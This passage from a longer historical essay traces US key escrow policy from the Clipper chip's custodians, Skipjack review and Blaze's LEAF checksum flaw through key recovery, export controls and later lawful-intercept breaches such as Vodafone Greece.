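According to Reno's announcement, the department chose NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division because they could protect sensitive information and respond promptly to requests. Jo Ann Harris, the head of the department's Criminal Division, gave a fuller account to a Senate subcommittee in May. The criteria she listed were experience with sensitive material, familiarity with communications and computers, the ability to issue keys around the clock, and a public reputation for being reliable and effective (Harris 1994, *Statement of Jo Ann Harris*). She said that executive agencies made sense "especially to get the system up and running", and stressed that the Automated Systems Division did not belong to any of the Treasury's law enforcement agencies.

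These criteria were sensible for running a service, but they did not include independence from the government that wanted the keys. Keeping one division separate from the Treasury's investigators did not protect it from pressure from the Treasury Secretary or the President.

Harris's better argument was that the keys gave the government no new power to listen. The investigating agency, a supervising prosecutor and a senior Justice Department official all had to approve the application for a federal criminal tap, and a judge had to find probable cause, before the tap could begin. The law already let agents decode what they lawfully intercepted. On this view, a custodian who reconsidered the order would only have repeated the judge's work.

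This is a good reason not to have custodians decide whether a tap is justified, but it does not explain why nobody outside the executive branch had to confirm that the order existed, was still in force and matched the request. That check would have been largely clerical and could have been quick.

The public had little chance to make this case before the government chose the custodians. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal bodies complained that NIST had asked for comments before the details of the escrow system were announced. Some argued that the government could not be an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that the custodians' identity was a policy matter separate from the technical standard and did not require public notice.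 Yet users would have had to trust the custodians as much as the cipher, because the two agencies together could decrypt every call.

### Courts, independent agencies and private custodians

On 10 February 1994, six days after the announcement, EFF reported that Vice President Al Gore thought the question of who held the keys needed more consideration. Froomkin's ideal custodian would have a clear legal charter, secure storage, public trust and insulation from police and intelligence agencies, and the same description would suit a custodian of chip records equally well. The federal courts resemble this ideal except for the storage, and some cryptographers had proposed giving the keys to judges. A court could then have released its share of a key together with the wiretap order.

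Having the judiciary hold the keys raised a constitutional problem. Froomkin regarded holding keys as an executive function, which judges may take on only if it is incidental to deciding cases, and most Clipper keys would never have been connected with any case. But Congress had already created a court solely to rule on FISA surveillance, and keeping keys was not much further from ordinary judging than that. Froomkin thought the question could be decided either way. The National Research Council raised the practical objection that if someone in the judiciary misused a key, other judges would have to rule on it.

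Froomkin wanted Congress to create independent agencies whose heads would be harder for a President to remove. In the meantime, the Commerce and Treasury Secretaries could publish regulations that gave the custodians a legal duty to refuse any release outside the rules. Changing published regulations would have been slower and more visible, although the custodians would still not have been independent.

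In October 1994, Representative George Brown introduced a bill to set rules for the system in law. Brown (1994), in *Encryption Standards and Procedures Act of 1994*, told the House that the administration was avoiding legislation because it wanted flexibility, and that this flexibility made people distrust Clipper. The bill would have placed legal duties on custodians and let people sue the government when an official wilfully disclosed a key without authority, though not when the official was merely careless. According to Froomkin, it would also have allowed the President to release keys to foreign governments without having to tell the chip's owner. Congress adjourned shortly after the bill was introduced, leaving too little time to pass it that year.

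Private custodians would have been further from the President's control. Owners might have chosen among several certified firms, each of which would have forfeited a bond if it failed to produce a key on a lawful demand. Froomkin saw no reason to think such firms less corruptible than the Justice Department, but spreading the keys among many of them would have limited the damage from any one breach. The government would then have needed a master list of which firm held each chip's key. The National Research Council warned that criminals might infiltrate a custodian or even set one up, and that many small custodians might each be less secure than a few well-funded ones.

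The council thought the best argument for government custody was that voters can replace a government that behaves badly. But voters can do this only if they find out about the bad behavior, and Clipper's rules allowed changes that voters might never hear about. The administration became more open to private custodians. *Key Escrow*, by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says that officials blamed much of the opposition on government custody and from 1994 began proposing that government-approved third parties hold the keys instead.

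## 1993–1995: public objections, a weak integrity check and few buyers

The choice of custodians was only one of the things people complained about after NIST published the draft standard on 30 July 1993. Comments came from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all of those from industry and individuals opposed the standard. NIST counted the objections and answered them in February 1994, in the same notice that approved the standard. These were some of the main ones:

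| Complaint | Industry organisations | Individuals | NIST's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice left out details of the escrow system, such as the custodians' names | 19 | 213 | The Attorney General decides these, and they are separate from the technical standard |
| This could be a first step towards banning other encryption | 5 | 200 | Use is voluntary, and the administration will not propose a law to limit encryption |
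| The system may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 | Decryption requires legal authority |
| The cipher is secret | 15 | 193 | Escrow would not work if NIST published it |
| The standard is premature while encryption policy is undecided | 8 | 181 | It gives federal agencies better protection than DES |
| US firms will lose sales abroad | 8 | 28 | They can still make other products |
| Criminals are unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 | The government will encourage widespread use |

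The figures for individuals mostly reflect how well EFF organised its supporters. EFF had collected 225 of the comments by e-mail and forwarded them to NIST. It had also made the first five complaints in the table itself, but not the last two, which far fewer individuals raised. The industry figures are better evidence, and most of the 22 organisations complained about the missing details. A member of NIST's advisory board called the notice "content-free". The government did not name the custodians until the day it announced it had adopted the standard.

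Some of the best objections each came from only one commenter. One industry organisation pointed out that a different design could stop a disclosed device unique key from unlocking all of its chip's past and future traffic. NIST replied that such controls were outside the scope of the standard, though future chips might include them. One individual objected that nothing in the chip enforced control by two parties, and NIST agreed that this had not been a design goal. Another asked for a guarantee that the two halves of each key were independent. NIST responded by adding a rule that each custodian would generate its own half, but the programming sessions at Torrance did not follow it.

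### The secret cipher and its reviewers

Skipjack was secret partly so that nobody could use it without escrow. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gave a second reason, which was that publication would have exposed design techniques taken from the ciphers that protected classified information. The secret was unlikely to last. Early estimates in NIST's notice were that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to overcome the chip's protection.

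Brickell and four other outside experts reviewed the cipher at NIST's invitation. Six of the 11 people NIST invited declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993). Reviewers had to get a security clearance and agree to report their findings publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. One of the five worked for AT&T and was helping to build the chip into its telephone device.

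The reviewers had good access but little time. At a three-day meeting in June 1993, Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA team that had tried to break it described the team's results. The reviewers met for another three days in July and finished their report on the 28th. The NSA had used dozens of evaluators, many of whom spent at least a year on the work. The reviewers could not repeat an evaluation of that size, so they mainly examined how the NSA had done it.

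They also ran some tests of their own, on an NSA supercomputer and with help from NSA staff. They looked for statistical links between the encrypted output and the key or message, for keys that might make the cipher easier to break, and for weakness against differential cryptanalysis, which studies how differences in the input affect the output. They found no problems and drew three conclusions:

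- Trying every key would not be a significant risk for 30 to 40 years. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, each extra bit of key would buy 18 months, so Skipjack's 24 extra bits would keep it harder to break than DES was in 1993 for another 36 years.
- There was no significant risk of a faster method of attack.
- The cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

The last conclusion was good news for users, but it also meant that they gained nothing from the secrecy, which protected the government's access and the NSA's design techniques.

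Later evidence gives the reviewers limited support. After the NSA published Skipjack in June 1998, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported on their first week of analysis in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Their main result was an attack on a variant of the cipher, not on Skipjack itself.

The more serious criticism was that the review covered too little. Jim Bidzos told Gomes that there were "a million other places" to tamper with the system, including the hardware. Bidzos had a commercial interest in saying so, since his company, RSA Data Security, sold a competing form of encryption, but his point was fair. The reviewers had been briefed on the LEAF, the access field sent with each call, and on how the chips got their keys. But parts of the escrow system were still unfinished, so the reviewers left everything except the cipher for a later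 report. A flaw in the LEAF made the front page of the *New York Times* the following year.

### What the 16-bit check could not detect

Matt Blaze, the AT&T cryptographer, found the flaw in early 1994 using equipment from the NSA. The agency had invited him to its headquarters and given him prototypes of Tessera, a card that encrypted e-mail and other computer data. The card contained Capstone, a more advanced chip than Clipper with the same escrow system. Blaze wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack while sending a LEAF that was useless to the government.

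The only real obstacle was a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip had the session key for the call, so it could test whether the checksum matched that key. But it could not check the other two parts of the LEAF, the sender's serial number and the encrypted copy of the session key, which investigators needed. It could not identify the chip that had sent the LEAF and did not have that chip's device unique key. Giving it that key would have solved this problem, but would also have let the recipient decrypt the sender's calls to other people.

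A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a meaningless LEAF would pass the test about once in 65,536 trials. Denning and Smid put the time for that many trials at about 42 minutes, or 38 milliseconds each. Blaze's draft paper gave 28 minutes. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average number of trials to about 4.3 billion, which would have taken about five years at Denning and Smid's rate. This would have deterred most people, although the receiving chip would still not have been able to check the parts of the LEAF that mattered.

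In a fact sheet that Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, NIST explained why the checksum was so short. Manufacturers had not wanted a checksum, because an error on a noisy line could make the receiving device reject a genuine LEAF. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF was no longer than 128 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 of these. The designers first planned a 25-bit serial number, then lengthened it to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could number their own chips. That left 16 bits for the checksum. If the designers had kept the shorter serial number and given the seven spare bits to the checksum, what took 42 minutes would have taken nearly four days.

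### The government's reply

The best of the government's several answers concerned telephones. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on 2 June 1994, quoted Blaze's remark that the delay was too long for secure telephone calls. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's device had no external connection for testing LEAFs and gave up if a valid one did not arrive within a short time. This largely answers Blaze's finding for the telephones then on sale. But the time limit was part of AT&T's product, not the chip, so the protection depended on every future manufacturer doing something similar.

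A time limit would have been little help with e-mail, because a sender can prepare a message hours before sending it. The government promised further safeguards in production models of the cards. Denning and Smid mention a counter that could pause or lock a card after too many faulty LEAFs. This would have made it much harder to find a false LEAF by trial and error, but it would not have helped the receiving chip recognise one found in another way, for example by extracting the secret methods from a chip.

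NIST also stressed that the technique did not expose anyone's messages, and said that the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it. Both points were reasonable, but neither helped investigators. Despite the secrecy, people could use Skipjack without escrow on the government's own hardware, even to communicate with ordinary users, whose devices would not have detected anything wrong.

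The custodians would not have noticed a false LEAF either. They would have held both genuine halves of the sender's device unique key, but that key would not have recovered the session key from a false LEAF. Investigators would have discovered this only when they tried to decrypt a call or message, perhaps years after the sender bought the device. Any kind of escrow carries this risk if nobody can test a deposit without opening it. A custodian of sealed chip records could likewise be holding false ones, and guarding them carefully would not help because they would have been false when they were deposited.

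### Why so few people bought it

NIST also argued in its statement that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose an easier method, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. This was true, and these easier methods were a bigger problem for the policy than Blaze's finding. NIST told the Senate that nobody could tell from the outside whether someone had encrypted a message with DES before sending it through a Clipper device. Investigators would have found the DES layer only after getting the key halves from both custodians and removing Clipper's encryption.

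Law-abiding customers had little reason to buy Clipper either. AT&T first offered its telephone device to business executives at $1,295, according to Gizmodo's *the short life and humiliating death of the clipper chip* (2023). Both people on a call needed one, so a private conversation required $2,590 of equipment. Escrow was not the reason for the high price, since Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* puts the initial cost of a programmed chip at $26, and AT&T quoted the government about $1,000 per device with either DES or Clipper.

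The cost of hardware mattered more for computers, where the alternative was software that cost almost nothing to copy. In February 1994 Senator Patty Murray downloaded an Austrian program that used DES to a laptop in her Senate office. She told NIST that a trade association had counted at least 120 DES or comparable programs worldwide. Some commenters on the draft standard had asked for a software version of Clipper, but NIST replied that software was hard to secure because it was easy to change. A working group was looking for a solution and expected to need at least two or three years. Clipper also could not communicate with products that used other ciphers, and only one company was making the chips.

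NIST acknowledged that some foreign buyers would avoid a product to which the US government had access, but hoped that others would care more about different threats. Its example was a pay-television company, which would worry more about viewers who did not pay than about American spies.

The government tried to create a market by buying the devices itself. In February 1993, FBI director William Sessions sent the White House a plan to buy 9,000 of them for about $9 million, probably with money from a Justice Department fund of seized assets (Sessions (1993), in *Clipper Encryption*). AT&T expected to have made 10,000 by April, so the government would have taken nearly all of them. According to Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note accompanying a photograph of the device, the government did become the only major customer, and most of the units it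 bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. AT&T also sold versions without Clipper, and a later Clipper model could switch to other ciphers to call those versions.

The planned escrow system was expensive for so few users. Its expected running costs were $16 million a year. The custodians held keys for 17,000 chips in March 1994, so this would have been about $940 per chip, almost the price of another telephone device. With a million chips, it would have been $16 per chip. Actual early spending was much lower. NIST reported about $268,000 for the first seven months of the 1994 financial year, and roughly four years of staff time plus $10,000 in travel for the year before. These figures exclude the NSA, which said it would report its spending separately.

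Blaze's finding may have hastened Clipper's end, but he thinks the scheme would probably have failed even with a stronger checksum, because customers would not pay for special hardware when software could do the same job. The sales evidence fits this view, since the government already had to provide most of the demand before anyone knew about the flaw. In June 1994 NIST told the Senate that the standard should stay in force however few private customers adopted it, because it still protected federal information. That was a fair defence of an encryption standard for government offices, but the police needed access to the calls of suspects, who could buy something else.

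## 1995–2000: key recovery and the end of the escrow policy

Clipper's custodians would release keys only to investigators, so escrow did nothing for the people who bought the product. Walker, Lipner and colleagues (1995), in *Commercial Key Escrow*, considered this Clipper's biggest problem. They worked for Trusted Information Systems, a security company with its own design to promote, but Clipper's poor sales supported their argument. They wanted to build escrow that companies would buy for their own purposes, and then let the police use it too. Such schemes, with private or corporate custodians, became known as key recovery.

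### Companies as their own custodians

In Walker and colleagues' design, a company would run a "data recovery centre" with a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt, and a secret key, which only the centre held and which was needed to decrypt the result. Whenever an employee encrypted a file, the software would encrypt the file's session key under the centre's public key and attach the result to the file. If the employee forgot a password or left the company, the centre could recover the session key. Police with legal authority would ask the company's managers for it. Individuals could subscribe to a commercial centre.

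This arrangement needed no database of keys, but the centre's secret key would open every file. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) ranked such designs among the worst possible for robustness, because a thief who stole that one key could read everything.

The company had also built a software version of Clipper that could detect the false LEAFs Blaze had found. It built the LEAF with public keys, so the receiving program could build its own copy and compare the two, which would reveal even a single wrong bit. The check did not stop two people who had both altered their software, and Walker and colleagues thought no design could stop them.

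Corporate self-escrow suited employers better than police, who would have had to ask a company for its keys even when they were investigating that company. The government therefore wanted a firm's key holders to be separate enough from its other staff that nobody under investigation would learn that keys had been released.

In 1996 the National Research Council listed ten alternatives to Clipper. One of them could split a master key among as many as 255 custodians, a set number of whom could together recover it. Another proposal, partial escrow, would have left part of the key with the user. If the custodians held 216 bits of a 256-bit key, the government would still have to search for the remaining 40 each time it wanted to read something. That would be practical for a few suspects but would take a great deal of computation for a whole population.

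### Export licences as a reward

The government had little power to make Americans use escrow, but it controlled exports of encryption. Software with 40-bit keys was fairly easy to export, but those keys were short enough for an attacker to try them all. In 1995 the administration offered the same treatment to software with 64-bit keys, provided that it was "properly escrowed". Under NIST's draft criteria of November 1995:

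- the encryption could not work until someone had deposited the key;
- the US government, or a foreign government that had an agreement with it, had to certify the custodian;
- encrypted data had to identify the custodian and the key;
- the product could not communicate with one whose escrow feature someone had disabled;
- users could not encrypt data several times over to make it stronger.

Even with escrow, exporters would have sold shorter keys than Clipper's 80 bits. The offer was attractive only because the ordinary limit was so low. Walker and colleagues said that export controls had also held back encryption inside the United States, presumably because software companies preferred to sell one version everywhere.

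In December 1996 the Commerce Department issued export regulations that envisaged a worldwide system of key recovery, in which custodians would have to answer government requests within two hours, day or night. The government also gave better export terms to companies that promised to put key recovery in future products. According to the preface added to *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), the export specifications dealt with whether authorised officials could recover a key, but not with the harder problem of keeping everyone else from doing so.

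The British government proposed instead to license "trusted third parties", which would manage customers' keys, and to grant licences only to those that escrowed the keys used for secrecy. Large companies could manage their own keys. Anderson and Roe (1997), in *The GCHQ Protocol and Its Problems*, doubted that smaller organisations could cope with the administration. They knew of a bank with 25,000 employees that needed about thirty people just to manage passwords for its central computers. The National Health Service had about 12,000 practices, hospitals and other providers, whose staff changed constantly.

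Anderson and Roe also warned against escrowing keys used for signatures. A police officer who obtains a suspect's bank statements may have evidence, but if the officer can also forge the suspect's cheques undetectably, the cheques prove nothing. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency behind the design, replied that it did not intend to derive signing keys from escrowed ones, but Anderson and Roe noted that the published protocol gave users no way to register signing keys they had generated themselves. The same objection applies to AI chips, because a custodian who held a chip's attestation key could forge the chip's reports.

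### Micali's checkable deposits

Ordinary secret sharing assumes that whoever divides the key is honest. A criminal could give each custodian a random number instead of a share of the key, and nobody would notice until a court ordered the custodians to reconstruct the key. Clipper avoided this by having the government generate the keys. *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Micali 1993) describes a scheme in which users generate their own keys and custodians can check their shares without seeing the whole key.

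The simplest version uses a large prime number *p* and another number *g*, both public. A user's secret key is a number *S*, and the public key is the remainder when *g*<sup>*S*</sup> is divided by *p*. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows an efficient way to work backwards to *S* when *p* is large and well chosen. With five custodians, registration goes like this:

1. The user picks five random numbers, the shares, whose sum is the secret key.
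2. For each share *s*, the user calculates a "public piece", the remainder of *g*<sup>*s*</sup>.
3. The user privately sends each custodian one share and its public piece.
4. Each custodian repeats the calculation. If the result matches, the custodian stores the share and signs the public piece.
5. A key centre multiplies the five signed pieces together. It approves the public key only if the remainder of the product equals that key.

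The last step works because multiplying powers of *g* adds their exponents. If every custodian has a share that matches its public piece, and the pieces multiply to the public key, the shares must add up to the secret key.

Small numbers show the arithmetic. Let *p* be 23 and *g* be 5, with three custodians:

| Custodian | Secret share | Public piece |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5<sup>3</sup> = 125, remainder 10 |
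| Second | 7 | 5<sup>7</sup> = 78,125, remainder 17 |
| Third | 9 | 5<sup>9</sup> = 1,953,125, remainder 11 |

The secret key is 3 + 7 + 9 = 19, and the public key is 7, the remainder when 5<sup>19</sup> is divided by 23. The centre multiplies 10 × 17 × 11 to get 1,870, which also leaves a remainder of 7, so it approves the key. If the user cheats by giving the first custodian 4 instead of 3, the custodian calculates 5<sup>4</sup> = 625, which leaves a remainder of 4 and does not match the public piece of 10. If the user also changes the public piece to 4, the custodian accepts it, but the centre's product then leaves a remainder of 12 instead of 7, so the centre refuses the key.

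Micali offered several refinements. The user could split a key separately for each of the ten possible groups of three custodians, so that any three of the five could recover it. A custodian could supply its share without learning whose key it was, so that it could not tip off the owner, but then it could not check the name against the court order.

Another refinement addressed a serious weakness of Clipper, in which a chip's device unique key opened all of its past and future calls. Each custodian would hold a starting number, and a one-way function would turn it into two numbers, then four, then eight, one for each of eight dates. If a court order covered the third to sixth dates, each custodian would release two of the four numbers from the middle stage. The police could use these to calculate the keys for those four dates and no others. The custodians could not check the starting numbers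 in advance, but they could still release the user's main secret key if the numbers proved false.

This design improved on Clipper by working in software, using public ciphers and not requiring a factory that knew the complete keys. *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994) reports that the US government acquired a licence to the technology.

Kilian had also found a serious flaw, described in *Failsafe Key Escrow Systems* (Leighton 1994). A valid share proves that the custodians can recover the registered secret key, but not that the user encrypts with it. A criminal could choose a registered public key that anyone could convert into a second public key, for a different cipher, using a published method. Only the criminal would know the second key's matching secret key. The custodians' shares would all be valid, but the key they recovered would not decrypt messages encrypted with the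 second key.

Leighton's remedy had the authorities add a random number to the user's choice after the user had committed to it, so that the user could not plan the final key. Leighton accepted that criminals could still agree on a secret in advance or use a different system. The remedy only ensured that the government's own directory of public keys would not help them. Young and Yung later proposed another software scheme designed to resist such hidden keys in *Auto-Recoverable Auto-Certifiable Cryptosystems*.

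Micali answered a similar objection by arguing that most criminals would find it inconvenient to make and distribute their own encryption. His argument was plausible if nearly all commercial products used escrow, but free unescrowed software already made it doubtful. He also considered the chance of anyone corrupting five out of five federal judges absolutely remote, yet conceded that a totalitarian government would choose custodians who would conspire. Checking the shares did not make the custodians independent.

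### What the 1996 study recommended

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy while the argument over Clipper continued. In its 1996 report, the council concluded that the benefits of more encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government gradually relax export controls and make products with 56-bit DES easy to export.

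The council's main reason was that encryption itself prevents crime and espionage. Businesses, government agencies and critical services all had information to protect, and most of it was unprotected. The council therefore said that escrowed encryption would improve confidentiality compared with the ordinary telephone calls and files of 1996. But it would provide less confidentiality than the same encryption without escrow, because someone could misuse the built-in access.

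The council therefore left escrow open as an option, recommending that the government first try it on its own communications to learn how it worked in practice. The NSA had already invited bids for 750,000 Fortezza cards (the renamed Tessera cards that Blaze had tested), mostly for military messages, so a large trial was likely. But defence staff would use whatever their department gave them, so the trial could show little about whether private customers would accept escrow.

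Some of the council's other recommendations would have improved security without preventing police wiretaps. For example, it wanted telephone companies to encrypt the radio link between a mobile phone and the network. That would have stopped eavesdroppers with radio scanners, but police could still have listened at the telephone company's switch.

### The 1997 report's arguments

In May 1997 Abelson and ten other cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, published the most influential technical case against key recovery. The government required any such system to provide access to calls as well as stored files, within two hours and without the user's knowledge, and to cover nearly all encryption products worldwide. The group argued that these requirements caused most of the problems, whether one custodian held the keys or many did.

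Their argument that key recovery creates new ways to lose a key came closest to a proof. Any recovery system adds a route to the data, and attackers can use it too. Because the route is secret from users, they cannot notice its misuse, although they have the most reason to look for it. Key recovery also ends forward secrecy. Two telephones can delete their session key after a call so that nobody can decrypt a recording later, but if the government must be able to recover the key, some way of recovering it has to survive. Better engineering can reduce how much a single theft exposes, as Micali's dated keys did, but it cannot remove the conflict between recovery and forward secrecy.

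The argument about insiders was sound but less exact. People in sensitive jobs had betrayed their employers before, and Abelson and colleagues saw no reason to expect better of key custodians, but they did not estimate how often this might happen. They conceded that splitting a key would reduce the danger, but said it would at least double the custodians' costs, partly because each share is usually as large as the whole key. They also warned that the reassembled key would be a new target. Threshold decryption avoids reassembling the key, although the decrypted data would still need protection.

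Scale made all of this harder. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request keys. The report counted over 800 encryption products worldwide and expected about 100 million internet users by 2000. A full system might have to cover hundreds of billions of session keys. For each request, a custodian would have to:

- identify the officer who sent it;
- verify the court order or other authority;
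- confirm that it had the right target and data;
- check the dates of the authorisation;
- recover the key or the data;
- put the result into the required format;
- send it securely to the right people;
- keep a reliable record.

The two-hour target left little time to investigate suspicious requests. Clipper's custodians had the same target but did not have to verify the order. Abelson and colleagues wanted real checks, but noted that even identifying officers would be difficult. Criminals could forge paper documents, and electronic identification would depend on the officers' own keys. Someone who stole one of those keys, or recovered it through the escrow system, could use it to request many others. A company avoids much of this problem because the person who recovers a key usually knows the employee who needs it.

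Abelson and colleagues thought a global key recovery system could cost many billions of dollars, directly and indirectly, but did not calculate a total. Custodians would need trusted staff around the clock, and software companies would have to redesign their products. Users would depend for years on a custodian that might go bankrupt or sell itself to one of their competitors. Without a total, nobody could compare the costs with the benefits to police, which their report deliberately left out.

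The report's boldest claim was that building such a system securely was beyond the "current competency of the field". This was an untested expert judgement, since nobody had tried to build the worldwide system. The flaws already found in Clipper supported it, because the NSA, which designed Clipper, had more experience than almost anyone. In the 1998 preface, Abelson and colleagues agreed that small recovery systems were not difficult to build. They said that advocates of large ones had to show that the benefits justified the risks, and they knew of no proposal that had undergone the necessary analysis.

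### How the policy ended

Congress considered both abolishing the controls and making access compulsory. The original SAFE bill would have confirmed Americans' right to use and sell encryption and relaxed the export rules. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee replaced the entire text. Its version, the *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997), still called key recovery agents voluntary, but anyone who sold encryption after 31 January 2000 without a way for authorised people to get immediate access could have faced up to five years in prison. People could have kept using products they already owned.

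In 1994 NIST had responded to fears of a ban by saying the administration would not propose one. That promise did not bind Congress, as the committee's bill showed. Neither version of the bill became law, so the government still depended on export controls to promote key recovery.

American export controls on encryption became harder to defend. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) attributes this to industry pressure during the dotcom boom, the growth of electronic commerce, resistance and looser export rules in the European Union, and court rulings. The European changes mattered because foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, so the American controls mainly cost American companies sales.

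The effect of the courts is easier to overstate, because no final ruling forced the government to abandon the controls. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion a few months later to let more judges rehear the case, but the government still faced a serious legal risk.

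In January 2000, shortly before the committee's ban would have taken effect, new rules let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length and no key recovery to most countries after a technical review. This removed companies' main incentive to adopt key recovery.

The Clipper standard remained a federal standard for another 15 years. NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) withdrew it on 19 October 2015, together with five other standards that the agency considered obsolete. The only organisation that commented supported the withdrawal, citing Skipjack, weaknesses in the standard and the potential misuse of escrowed keys, but NIST's stated reason was that nobody had kept the six standards up to date.

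### Technical, economic and political explanations

Weak demand best explains why voluntary escrow failed. Companies had a reason to recover stored files, but wiretaps required the keys to telephone calls, which almost nobody else needed once a call had ended. Private custodians made escrow more useful to employers but did not create a need to recover call keys. Export licences encouraged software companies to offer key recovery but gave their customers no reason to want it.

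For political reasons, the government could not make up for the lack of demand for escrowed products. It would have needed Congress to ban unescrowed products and other countries to adopt similar rules, and it got neither. It relied on export controls instead, which worked only while American companies had more to gain from a licence than from fighting the policy.

The influence of the technical objections is harder to judge. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their earlier findings had helped policymakers decide against compulsory access, but they were assessing their own influence. The government kept promoting escrow after Blaze's discovery in 1994 and for more than two years after the 1997 report, so technical criticism alone was evidently not enough to end the policy. The criticism made the policy look more expensive and gave industry a respectable argument that did not depend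 on lost sales. It is unknown whether a worldwide recovery system would have failed as badly as the report predicted, because the policy ended before anyone built one.

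## 2000–2015: breaches of lawful access systems and the "Keys Under Doormats" report

Nobody built a worldwide key recovery system, but telephone companies built wiretapping into their networks. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required carriers to be able to pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to investigators with a court order. Yates and Comey (2015), then deputy attorney general and FBI director, told the Senate in a joint statement that a carrier had to decrypt a call only if it had supplied the encryption and still had the information needed to reverse it. These wiretap systems were a working form of exceptional access, although they held no escrowed keys, and some of them failed. In July 2015 Abelson and colleagues used those failures as evidence in *Keys Under Doormats*, the sequel to their 1997 report on key recovery.

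### Vodafone Greece

In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded the software on its Ericsson telephone switches. The new software could copy a call to a second line, which is how police wiretaps work. Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's full wiretap package, so it lacked the program that operators use to set up wiretaps and keep a record of them. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed hidden software in the switches and began using the copying function.

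Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The hidden software sent copies of calls on about 100 mobile phones to 14 others, where the intruders could listen to them and probably record them. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Abelson and colleagues describe the victims as 100 senior members of the government and say the tapping lasted ten months. Both details are slightly off, since some victims held no government post and *The Athens Affair* gives a timeline of about seven months.

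With the full package, Vodafone would have had a list of the wiretaps its operators had requested. An auditor could have compared that list with the switch's list of active wiretaps and investigated any that nobody had requested. That check might still have failed, because the intruders also kept their wiretaps off the switch's list.

The intruders were discovered after an update to their software on 24 January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and Ericsson reported the hidden software on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive ordered staff to remove it, which probably warned the intruders before police could trace the 14 phones. Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence. An upgrade wiped access logs, staff destroyed visitor books on the usual schedule, and the switches had kept their transaction logs for only five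 days. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006. When "Keys Under Doormats" was published, nobody had publicly established who was responsible.

In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Bellovin, who later co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, concluded that logging and process are very important, and not only for security staff. An ordinary fault report about undelivered messages had exposed the intruders.

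The Greek case is good evidence that a wiretap function can endanger customers even if the company never uses it. It is weaker evidence about key custody, because the intruders did not need to steal any keys. They also never submitted a request, so stricter approval rules would not have stopped them.

### Telecom Italia, Google and the NSA's tests

According to "Keys Under Doormats", insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people in Italy between 1996 and 2006, including politicians, judges, journalists and business leaders. The motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail. The report concludes that no major business or political deal in Italy was truly private, but the figures don't support so broad a claim. About one Italian in 10,000 was wiretapped, and although many of them were prominent, nobody knows how many deals their calls covered.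 Split custody is designed to prevent this kind of abuse, and it might have helped here if the corrupt insiders had not controlled both halves of the process.

In May 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese hackers had gained access to sensitive data at Google. Abelson and colleagues describe this data as Google's database of surveillance targets and presume that the hackers wanted it for counterintelligence. The list of targets would have been useful even without any messages, because a spy who finds their account on it knows to stop using that account. A custodian of chip records could create a similar list just by logging which companies' records investigators had asked to see.

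The NSA's tests of telephone switches are the most striking of the four cases but also the hardest to check. The agency examined switches built to comply with wiretapping requirements and found security problems in every one submitted. The source is a private communication in December 2011 from Richard George, a former NSA technical director, to Susan Landau, one of the report's authors. George was in a good position to know, but the report does not specify how many switches the agency tested or how serious the problems were.

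In 2010, an IBM researcher showed that a Cisco design for intercepting internet traffic was insecure. The design had been public for several years, and several European carriers were already using insecure versions of it.

Abelson and colleagues call the number of such cases small but troubling. They do not estimate how many wiretap systems operated without a breach, so one cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases. Some breaches have probably gone undiscovered, since the Greek intruders went unnoticed for months and the Italian wiretapping apparently continued for ten years.

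### Why the debate returned

Until September 2014, investigators with a search warrant could read the contents of a locked iPhone. Apple then released a new operating system, iOS 8, that prevented even Apple from reading them. Messaging services were also adopting end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys. In October Comey warned in a speech that law enforcement was "going dark", and in January 2015 the British prime minister, David Cameron, said the country should not allow communications that the government could not read even with a signed warrant.

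Abelson and colleagues published their reply on 6 July 2015, two days before Comey testified to two Senate committees. Most of the 15 authors had worked on the 1997 report. Since no government had published a design, they imagined two systems to analyse: a messaging application with users worldwide, and a smartphone that could be unlocked for the police.

### Forward secrecy and forged messages

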